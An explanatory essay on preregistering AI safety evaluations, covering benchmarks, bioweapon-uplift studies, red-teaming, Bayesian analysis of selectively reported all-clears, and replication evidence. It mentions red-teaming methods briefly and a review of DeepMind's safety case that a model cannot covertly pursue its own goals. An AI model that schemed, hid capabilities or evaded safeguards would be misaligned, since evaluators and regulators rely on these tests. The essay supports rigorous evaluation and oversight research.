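# Preregistration of AI evaluations and the weight given to their results

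## What preregistration is and who judges AI evaluations

Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, in a document (the registration) whose date other people can verify. Medical researchers adopted the practice for drug trials, and psychologists and economists took it up later, after many published findings failed to replicate. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Since about 2023, the leading developers have tied model release decisions to such tests. Governments have begun to rely on these tests too, but evaluators preregister very few of them.

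The case for preregistering AI evaluations rests mostly on an analogy with drug trials. If fixing a plan in advance makes a trial's results more believable, it should do the same for a finding such as "this model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen". How far the analogy holds depends on what the evaluations look like and who has to believe the results.

### What an AI evaluation is

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting. Each of these involves choices. Evaluations also differ in what they test. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) lists an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the change in human performance with access to AI.

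The simplest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of how much the format can matter. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version where the model picks one answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its own recommended format, where the model has to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. So one format showed no progress in virology between the two models and the other showed a fair amount. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't have been ignoring it.)

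An agent task gives the model a goal and tools instead of a question, and graders check how far it gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes the long-form virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio. These tasks test whether a model can help people with little expertise through the core steps of a biological threat.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Anthropic ran one in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other group also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no other such trial among seven developers that July. With groups this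 small, one or two unusually able participants could change the result substantially.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to get round a model's safeguards. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions methods such as misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. Red-teamers follow up whatever seems to be working, so a detailed plan probably suits them less than it suits people running benchmarks.

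Any of these methods can serve as a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's capabilities. If testers put little effort into elicitation, the model scores low even if it has the capability.

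### How a result reaches a decision

*Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind most dangerous-capability testing. Evaluators start with a way a future system could cause harm. They work out which abilities would appear before the dangerous ones, design proxy tasks for those earlier abilities, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model ever can, the developer should stop development or deployment until it has taken enough precautions. This reasoning assumes that the earlier abilities appear long enough before the dangerous ones for someone to notice.

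Developers write this logic into a safety framework, a published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams typically assess the model's capabilities and then its mitigations, and that outsiders may confirm either. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) begins with preliminary tests and moves to deeper ones, with fuller elicitation, if the first round can't rule out a hazardous capability. Its developer takes outside advice on test protocols only "as deemed appropriate", so the paper gives it a score of 25% on that point.

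The results then appear in a system card (some developers say "model card" or "model report"), a document that accompanies the release. In a card from February 2026, Anthropic put the evaluations under its safety framework from page 166 on, after a section on model welfare. According to the essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, the most important step in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the one where the biological-risk tests help a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determine that a particular tier of safeguards is appropriate. The developer usually both writes up the result and has more power than any other reader over what happens next.

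Outside evaluators have less access to models, and they get it late. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research says evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The British government's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds that companies have no obligation to listen to such testers.

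Regulators are even further removed from the evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires companies to use standardised methods to test their general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). The US government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Dave and colleagues write that regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly and rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Funders and customers have much the same material but less leverage.

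Most readers also can't check one report against another. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Readers who can't check a result have to judge the procedure instead, and a registration is evidence about the procedure.

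### Registrations, registered reports and pre-analysis plans

A registration can be a short web form or a document of many pages. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes its core as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. A good registration also includes a decision rule, set before testing, that links possible results to conclusions or actions. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the software wrapped around a model (its scaffold) changes its scores on safety benchmarks. The registration specified that scores would count as equivalent if they differed by no more than 2 percentage points in either direction. Two of the three scaffolds shifted the pooled score by 0.8 points. Because the margin was set in advance, readers don't have to wonder whether the author decided that 0.8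 was small after seeing it.

Outsiders need to be able to verify when a plan was frozen. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was frozen at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026, and the paper prints the plan's hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the file. Anyone with a copy of the plan can check it against the hash. But the time of the freeze is recorded only in a private repository, so outsiders have to take the researchers' word for it.

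In a registered report, unlike a simple registration, peer reviewers assess the plan and the journal accepts the paper before any results exist, so publication can't depend on the results. Economists call a document that specifies how they will analyse the data, often down to the exact regressions and subgroups, a "pre-analysis plan". It may accompany a brief registration or stand alone. Economists sometimes write one after the fieldwork ends but before anyone has looked at the outcomes, which is looser than strict preregistration.

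### The problems registration addresses

Every study leaves researchers some defensible choices that they can make after seeing the data and that can change the result. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. For example, a team might test whether a chatbot helps novices plan laboratory work when in fact it doesn't.

The team could p-hack, trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. In most fields, a result is significant if a pattern at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. With 20 independent analyses and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, though still well above 5%. P-hacking is very easy in experiments on AI, where trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies.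 Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an arbitrary number, varying things like the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. Depending on the version, language models showed strong human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse.

Hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it came before them. For example, a team might measure eight laboratory skills, see a gain only in troubleshooting, and write an introduction explaining why AI would be expected to help with troubleshooting in particular. Readers then mistake an unexpected result for a successful prediction. This can happen without dishonesty, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, treat it as a form of hindsight bias.

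Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered. Suppose a study's plan named finishing the whole procedure as the main outcome. The groups with and without the chatbot tie on that measure, but the chatbot group completes slightly more individual steps, and the paper presents steps as its main result. Both numbers are accurate, so only someone who has the original plan can tell that the team registered a different outcome.

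Unpublished null results are a problem for the literature as a whole. For example, ten teams might run the same study. Nine find no effect and don't publish, while one gets a positive result by chance and publishes it. A reader searching for evidence then finds only the positive study. A public registry would at least list the other nine. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams say AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

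In all these examples, the researchers hope to find an effect, as a drug company does. A developer testing its own model for bioweapon uplift would usually rather find nothing. The main concern is then choices that could hide an effect, such as a carelessly written prompt, too few participants or an overly strict grader. Someone still has to set the choices beforehand, but psychology's advice on which ones to set doesn't automatically apply here.

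### Practice in 2026

Registration is routine for drug trials, and medical funders require it. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and holds over half a million entries, by Vaccaro's count. In psychology, registration is common but not universal. The main registry for the social and behavioural sciences, run by the Open Science Framework (OSF), has more than 100,000 public registrations.

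Preregistration of AI evaluations is rare and almost entirely voluntary. Gringras, in a version of the paper dated October 2026, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The remark is made in passing and isn't based on a count, but other sources are consistent with it. Reed and colleagues read three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 and found that none gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong. The STREAM reporting standard covers preregistration under the same item. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote in 2025 that AI research venues don't require preregistration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a workshop on the registered-report model at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020, and a successor to it, but Vaccaro was still urging conferences to encourage or require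 registration in 2026.

There are several proposals for preregistering AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data and later explain any departures from it. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their reporting framework, although their software leaves it to separate registries, and they preregistered their own literature review. UK AISI reports that an international network of similar institutes agrees that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, which is much less than registering an analysis.

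Those who do preregister do so voluntarily. Gringras registered the scaffold study on the OSF, and the research group Active Site preregistered a laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology. The most convincing design may be that of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which fixed its datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models that came out afterwards. The researchers could not have seen the results in advance, because the models didn't exist yet.

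All this describes only the public record. Developers rarely document their internal safety evaluations for outsiders, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) found, so some may well write careful plans that nobody else sees.

### Three separate questions

A private plan of that kind might improve a developer's results without giving outsiders a reason to trust them more. So it helps to split the question of whether registration "works" into three.

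The natural way to test whether registration makes results more reliable is to see whether registered findings hold up more often than unregistered ones. But careful researchers may be the ones who choose to register, so any difference could come from their care rather than from registration.

Registration should raise a reader's confidence in a result only if it raises the result's likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluation reports "no dangerous capability" 95% of the time when the model lacks the capability and 30% of the time when the model has it (the false negative rate). That report then favours absence by 0.95 to 0.30, or about 3 to 1. If the evaluators could choose among set-ups after seeing scores, and this raised the false negative rate to 60%, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 to 1. A registration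 that rules out such choices prevents that drop. If the 30% comes from weak elicitation that the evaluators wrote into the plan, registering the plan does not change the ratio.

Finding out whether registration raises readers' confidence requires experiments on people. For instance, researchers could show two groups the same result and include the registration for only one of them. Readers might ignore the registration, or they might treat the word "preregistered" as a seal of quality and trust the result more than it deserves.

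The answers can differ even for a single study. Gringras registered a set of items as a test of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, but later realised that the items didn't test a safety property. Gringras then added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the original items as a control. Registration hadn't made the items valid, but it left a record of the change, which a reader could take as a sign of an honest study or a careless one.

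## How much a registration should raise confidence

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after a result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a study then supports it. If such studies support a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 16. The odds become 16 to 9, which is a 64% chance that the claim is true.

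A registration carries no information about whether the claim is true, so it shouldn't change the 10% prior, and it usually has little bearing on the 80% power. It can change the reader's estimate of the 5% false-positive rate, since p-hacking could have pushed the real rate much higher. The value of a registration therefore depends on what rate the reader would have assumed without it, and sensible readers can disagree widely about that.

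### What to assume without a registration

In *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023) model how much a registration should raise confidence, using "theoretical risk", the chance that a study fails to support a hypothesis when the hypothesis is false. In a simple significance test, this is one minus the false positive rate, so a test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% has a nominal theoretical risk of 99%. But a reader can't see whether the researchers dropped outliers, switched estimators or broadened the population they sampled, and such choices tend to make false support more likely. Peikert and colleagues therefore treat the nominal figure as an upper limit on the actual theoretical risk.

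To represent a reader who has no idea how far below, they spread that reader's belief evenly over every false positive rate from the official one up to 100%. Write h for the prior probability of the hypothesis, d for the study's power (the chance that it finds support if the hypothesis is true) and τ for the theoretical risk on paper. A reader who knows that the real risk equals τ has a posterior of

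hd / [hd + (1 − h)(1 − τ)]

The uncertain reader gets a different posterior for each possible false positive rate, and the average of them all is

[hd / ((1 − h)τ)] × ln{ [hd + (1 − h)] / [hd + (1 − h)(1 − τ)] }

In Peikert and colleagues' main example, the prior is 0.1, the power is 0.8 and the nominal false positive rate is 1%. A reader who is certain of that rate reaches a posterior probability of 0.08/0.089, or about 90%. A reader who is uncertain of it reaches (0.08/0.891) × ln(0.98/0.089), or about 22%. Peikert and colleagues place a registered study that kept to its plan near 90% and an unregistered study closer to 22%.

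They also work out a looser study, with a false positive rate of 0.20. A reader who knows the rate reaches 0.31, against 0.15 for one who doesn't. So registration can help exploratory work too, provided that the plan makes clear how much exploring the researchers will do. This goes against a common view that only strict tests of a prediction are worth registering. (At 0.31 the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.)

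The 22% rests on a very pessimistic assumption. An even spread of false positive rates from 1% to 100% averages about 50%, so this reader thinks a typical unregistered study of a false claim would find support half the time. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which varying five ordinary choices in a psychology study raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%. A reader might instead think that one unregistered study in five has a 60% rate and the other four have a 5% rate. The average rate is then 16%, and with the same prior and power the posterior is 36%. A registration that guaranteed the 5% rate would raise the posterior to 64%, a large gain but much smaller than the jump from 22% to 90%.

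Averaging the posteriors also has a problem. Sloppy studies support false claims more often, so a supportive result is itself a reason to suspect that the study was sloppy. To follow Bayes' rule fully, a reader should average the false positive rates first and then compute a single posterior. That gives about 15% instead of 22% in the main example, and 13% instead of 15% in the looser one. Only the average rate affects this posterior, so a registration should raise a reader's confidence only if it lowers the false positive rate they expect, not merely because it makes them more certain of that rate. If the plan shows that the researchers gave themselves more freedom than the reader had assumed, it should lower the reader's confidence.

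### One test or the lowest of ten

In AI evaluations, the worry is usually a false all-clear. Suppose a reader gives a 0.7 chance that a model lacks some dangerous capability. The evaluation gives an all-clear 95% of the time if the model lacks the capability and 10% of the time if the model has it. An all-clear from one test, with the set-up fixed beforehand, has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The prior odds are 0.7 to 0.3, about 2.3 to 1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96 that the model lacks the capability.

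Now suppose the evaluators tried ten configurations and reported only the lowest score. They can report an all-clear if any of the ten gave one. When the model has the capability, each configuration detects it 90% of the time, but all ten detect it only 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%, so at least one misses it in the other 65% of cases. When the model lacks the capability, at least one of the ten is practically certain to give an all-clear. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.65, or 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence that the model lacks the capability only from 0.7 to about 0.78. The figures are the same if the evaluators try one configuration at a time and stop at the first all-clear.

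The 65% depends on the ten configurations being independent: if the model has the capability, a miss in one configuration doesn't make a miss in another any more likely. Real configurations often share tasks, graders and blind spots. If their misses always coincided, the ten tests would amount to one, picking the lowest would change nothing, and the ratio would go back to 9.5. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests a beta-binomial model for a related problem, prompts that come from the same template. With a correlation of 0.5 between configurations, that model puts the chance of at least one miss at about 26% and the posterior at about 0.90. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. (Misses that tended to avoid one another would be worse still, but there is seldom a reason to expect that.)

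Testing ten configurations would give much stronger evidence than testing one if evaluators committed beforehand to giving an all-clear only when the highest of the ten scores is low enough.

| What the evaluators report | Chance of an all-clear if the capability is absent | Chance if it is present | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed test | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.96 |
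| Lowest of ten, independent | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Lowest of ten, correlation 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| Highest of ten, correlation 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.013 | 65 | 0.99 |

If the ten scores were independent, the ratio for the highest would run into the billions, which nobody should believe. So correlation between the scores makes picking the lowest less harmful, but it also makes ten honest all-clears weaker evidence.

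A reader often won't know whether the evaluators ran one test or picked from ten. If the reader thinks the two equally likely and treats the ten tests as independent, they should average the probabilities of an all-clear under the two procedures. This gives 0.975 if the capability is absent and 0.376 if it is present, for a ratio of 2.6 and a posterior of 0.86 that it is absent. Averaging the two posteriors, 0.96 and 0.78, gives 0.87, which is slightly too high because an all-clear makes it a little more likely that the evaluators picked from ten. A more trusting reader, who gave picking only a 10% chance, would have a posterior of 0.93. A registration that actually ruled out picking would bring both readers to 0.96, raising the first reader's confidence by ten percentage points and the second's by about two.

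Whether a gain of that size matters depends on the decision. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is safe are at least as large as the loss from a wrong release divided by the loss from a needless delay. If the loss from a wrong release is 20 times as large, the odds have to be at least 20 to 1. The registered test gives odds of 22 to 1, which is enough, but the reader who is unsure about picking has odds of only 6 to 1. If the loss is 100 times as large, neither is enough, and the registration makes no difference to the decision. An all-clear from all ten configurations would still be enough, at about 150 to 1.

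The 10% false negative rate in this example is invented; in practice someone has to measure it. Kaur's method is to run the same procedure, as a positive control, on a reference model known to have the capability and count how often the procedure misses it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. A registration can't supply the missing rate or make a weak test strong. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output. This result favours a harm rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by about 14 to 1, but it favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. In the second comparison, there is little evidence for a registration to protect.

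Estimating likelihood ratios for a real evaluation may be harder than doing the arithmetic with them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They considered publishing likelihood ratios but used verbal grades instead, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. A registration would have done little to settle their main disputes, which were about what the tasks measured.

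### Whether the time of a prediction matters

In the argument so far, registration is useful only because the evaluators might have hidden something. An older question is whether a prediction made in advance deserves extra credit even when nobody has hidden anything.

Choi reports in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that philosophers widely reject the idea that a result supports a theory more just because it came after the theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein discovered general relativity, and scientists still took it as strong confirmation of the theory. On the more popular view, the anomaly supports the theory strongly because Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory.

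An advance prediction can still be a sign that the method behind it is reliable. Choi describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher in which someone flips a coin 99 times and gets a sequence with no visible pattern. Peter predicts every flip correctly, while Adel writes down each result after seeing it. Both then predict heads on the 100th flip. Maher would give Adel's prediction a probability of one half and Peter's close to 1, because 99 correct predictions suggest that Peter has a reliable method. Choi argues that readers can judge a method's reliability only if they can also see its failures, and a registry helps to keep those in view. The worth of one registration therefore depends on the team's other registrations. If a developer registers ten separate tests and publishes only the one with the lowest score, the reader is back at 0.78, even though the published test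 followed its plan exactly.

The strongest challenge to registration in statistics comes from the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept. It holds that the evidence data provide about rival hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent succeeds at a task more than half the time. The agent succeeds in 9 of 12 runs, and the last run is its third failure. The p-value is 0.073 if the evaluator planned to stop after 12 runs, but 0.033, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, if the plan was to stop at the third failure. The probability of that exact sequence of successes and failures is the same under both plans, whatever the agent's true success rate. The evidence is therefore the same under the likelihood principle, and registering the stopping rule adds nothing to it.

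*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) quotes Rosenkrantz's general conclusion from 1977 that it is irrelevant whether someone thought of a hypothesis beforehand or introduced it to explain known effects. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, rejects this principle. In Mayo's error-statistical account, data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. A model that has the capability would fail the fixed test 90% of the time, but would fail all ten configurations only 35% of the time. Mayo counts that difference as part of the evidence. A Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule may reach the same assessment either way, but trying ten configurations raises the chance of reaching it wrongly.

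Bayesians can reply that this damage is limited. When an evaluator compares two exact hypotheses, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the false one is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks at the data.

For most AI evaluations, the two schools should still agree about registration. The likelihood principle applies to everything the reader has observed. If the evaluators publish all ten scores, a Bayesian uses all ten and doesn't care which came first. If they publish only the lowest, the reader has observed the lowest of an unknown number of scores, and even a strict Bayesian has to work out how probable that observation is, which is the calculation that gave 0.78.

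The two philosophies do disagree when the evaluators would have tried ten configurations but stopped after the first gave an all-clear. Peikert and colleagues discuss a case like this and would still count every analysis the researchers were prepared to run, though they concede that this intuition doesn't always hold. If the reader knows that the evaluators ran only one configuration, the likelihood principle gives the better answer for that one model, and the ratio is still 9.5. But a regulator that routinely accepted evaluations run this way would pass 65% of the dangerous models it saw. Mayo quotes the statistician Richard Royall, a defender of the likelihood view, as accepting that error probabilities matter when planning studies. A regulator writing a rule for many future evaluations is planning studies, so it has reason to want registration under either philosophy.

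Mayo also gives cases where searching through data does no harm. If the police search a whole DNA database and find one match, the match is still good evidence, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. The same is true of some AI results. If a model writes a working exploit on its 500th attempt, that still shows the model can write one, though not how often. Registration is therefore much more important for an all-clear than for a demonstration that a model has a capability.

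In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, Rubin (2024) disputes the link between registration and severity on two grounds. First, Karl Popper measured severity by how much more probable a hypothesis makes the evidence than background knowledge alone does. That ratio doesn't include how a researcher chose the hypothesis or the data, so Rubin concludes that registration can't help anyone assess severity. Second, Popper relied on other scientists to criticise a biased colleague's theory.

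Rubin accepts that registration may help with Mayo's kind of severity, but only if researchers never depart from the plan. Once they may depart from it for good reasons, nobody knows how many departures there would be over many repetitions, so nobody knows the error rate. This is correct for exact error rates, but a rough bound is often enough for readers. If departures left the evaluators two independent configurations to choose between instead of ten, an all-clear would still have a ratio of about 5 and a posterior of 0.92. Peikert and colleagues point out that refusing to depart can be worse. If some values are missing and the plan doesn't cover that, the researchers either improvise or learn nothing.

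### Whether open data would do instead

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) argues that readers need good reasons for the analysis, public data, materials and code, and checks that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. They don't need to know what the researchers originally planned. Rubin's example is a study that tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, finds one only for green, and concludes that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne. A registration would expose the other 19 tests, but so would the public data. Researchers could delete the data for the other colours, but that would be fraud, and people prepared to commit fraud could also register a study after running it.

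Arguments that readers don't need a registered plan work well for an open-weight model and a public benchmark. Anyone can run the other nine configurations, and their results are more informative than a promise about one. These arguments work much less well for a developer's tests of its own unreleased model. In psychology the discarded variable is usually in the same file as the reported one, whereas a discarded run of an AI evaluation is often a separate file. The evaluators can leave it out as a trial run or a bug, probably without feeling that they have been dishonest. Developers may also have good reasons to keep model weights and dangerous tasks private, and then outsiders can't do the checks that Rubin wants in place of registration.

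Rubin also regards null results as an absence of evidence, and so sees little value in disclosing more of them. That view doesn't apply to a capability test with a known false negative rate. The all-clear from the fixed test above is a null result with a likelihood ratio of 9.5.

The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* makes a related objection using a real project, in which 29 teams analysed the same data to see whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams came to different conclusions. If the organisers had told a random subset of teams to register their plans, giving registered analyses more weight could make the answer about referees depend on which teams were picked, which is absurd.

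When a reader can see all 29 analyses, registration should carry no weight, and disagreement among equally good analyses is a sign that the data can't answer the question. But a reader of an AI evaluation typically sees one analysis and has to guess how the evaluators chose it. Registration removes the suspicion that they chose it for its result. It doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer, which can be learned only by running the alternatives.

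### Whether registration is redundant

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best", goes further. In their view, how much a statistical test can show depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it. If someone registered a randomly chosen prediction and it turned out to be right, nobody should trust the "theory" that produced it. They argue that a strong theory dictates which comparisons to make, leaving little room to search for a favourable result. An explanation thought up afterwards can also face tests just as rigorous as one thought up before. They also doubt that writing a plan helps people think better, because it may prompt more thinking but doesn't teach anyone how to improve a theory.

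Wagenmakers, a Bayesian psychologist, replied almost sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* and found ten points of agreement with the critics, including that registration doesn't make up for weak theory and that unregistered work can be excellent. Wagenmakers grants that an ideal Bayesian robot with complete and unbiased data would not need registration. But human researchers adjust what they find plausible after seeing the results, and they receive other people's data with conditions, participants or whole studies missing. Astrophysicists have much stronger theories than psychologists and still use blinded analyses, which hide the real outcome until the analysis is fixed. Wagenmakers challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that leaves no choice about how to test it.

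That challenge would be at least as hard to meet for AI evaluations, since no theory determines the right prompt, toolset or number of attempts for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. So Wagenmakers has the better case on whether registration is redundant. But Szollosi and colleagues are right that much of the doubt is about whether the test measures what it is meant to. A proxy task that has little to do with the dangerous capability will miss it even if the task is registered, and in the DeepMind review this doubt mattered more than how to combine the results.

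Maziarz points out that when small changes in design can change the results, researchers can choose and register a design likely to give the answer they want. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and Wagenmakers' reply doesn't resolve it. For example, an evaluator could try ten configurations in private, register the one with the lowest score and run it again. If the low score was a fluke, the repeat is as good as a fixed test and the reader can raise their confidence to 0.96. If the configuration reliably fails to bring out the capability, the repeat will miss it again and the reader's confidence should stay near 0.78. Vaccaro's registration template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, because without that history a reader can't tell how much selection happened before the plan was fixed.

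## Whether registered studies have proved more reliable

The most direct test would be to repeat a few hundred registered and unregistered studies and compare how many of each replicate, but nobody seems to have done this. Researchers have mostly counted easier things, such as how often registered studies report a positive result (one that supports the hypothesis) and how many results fall just inside the threshold for statistical significance. These counts are hard to interpret. Registered studies could report fewer positive results because the researchers did less p-hacking, or because they tested less promising ideas.

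### Replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, and only 36% of those produced significant results in the same direction when repeated. The rate was lowest, at 23%, for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Klonsky (2024), in *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, finds this revealing because that journal had come to require several studies per paper, which should have made its findings more reliable.

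The original studies dated from before registration was common in psychology, so the project shows how unreliable an unregistered literature can be, but not what registration would have changed. Small samples, journals' preference for positive results and differences between the original and repeat experiments would all lower the replication rate, and registration addresses only some of these problems.

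In a larger project published in April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the same standard, 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Psychologists began registering studies during that period, but Tyner and colleagues didn't examine what predicts success, so they didn't compare registered and unregistered work. They found no significant trend by year of publication, which is very weak evidence against a large effect from any of the reforms of those years, since probably few of the papers were registered.

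The comparison may be missing because it would require a large sample. To have an 80% chance of telling a 50% replication rate from a 65% one, a project would need about 170 registered findings and 170 unregistered ones, twice as many papers as Tyner and colleagues covered.

In medicine, it is also unclear whether registration itself makes studies more reliable. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a higher replication rate than earlier studies had found, and little sign of inflated effects. It names registration, randomisation and blinding as possible reasons, but leaves the question to further research.

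### The Protzko retraction

For about ten months, one paper seemed to provide the missing evidence. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported on 16 recent findings from studies that had used four practices: confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and the effects were on average 97% as large as the originals. That replication rate looked far better than the earlier figure of 36%. The paper concluded that the result "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods".

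Even at face value, this result did little to show whether registration improves reliability. All 16 findings came from studies that used all four practices, so the large samples alone could explain the replication rate. There was also no comparison group of findings that the same laboratories had produced without those practices. In a critique of the paper, Bak-Coleman and Devezer also questioned how the team had calculated the replication rate.

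The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months after receiving that critique, as Jessica (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, and retracted the paper in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which says that the team had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the paper's title, although the paper said it had. The notice also says that the paper misstated what the project was designed to test, that the team knew the data when it chose outcome measures and analyses, and that it reported data and analyses incompletely.

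These concerns apply more to the project that pooled the findings than to the 16 experiments in it. The 86% is therefore not evidence for or against registration. The case does show that the word "preregistered" deserves little trust when nobody has compared it with the registration document. Brian Nosek, one of the best-known advocates of preregistration, was an author, and the false statement still got through peer review at a leading journal.

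### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined the 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

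Some evidence suggests that registration contributed to this. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success. Of the 30 earlier papers, 7 hadn't named a main outcome.

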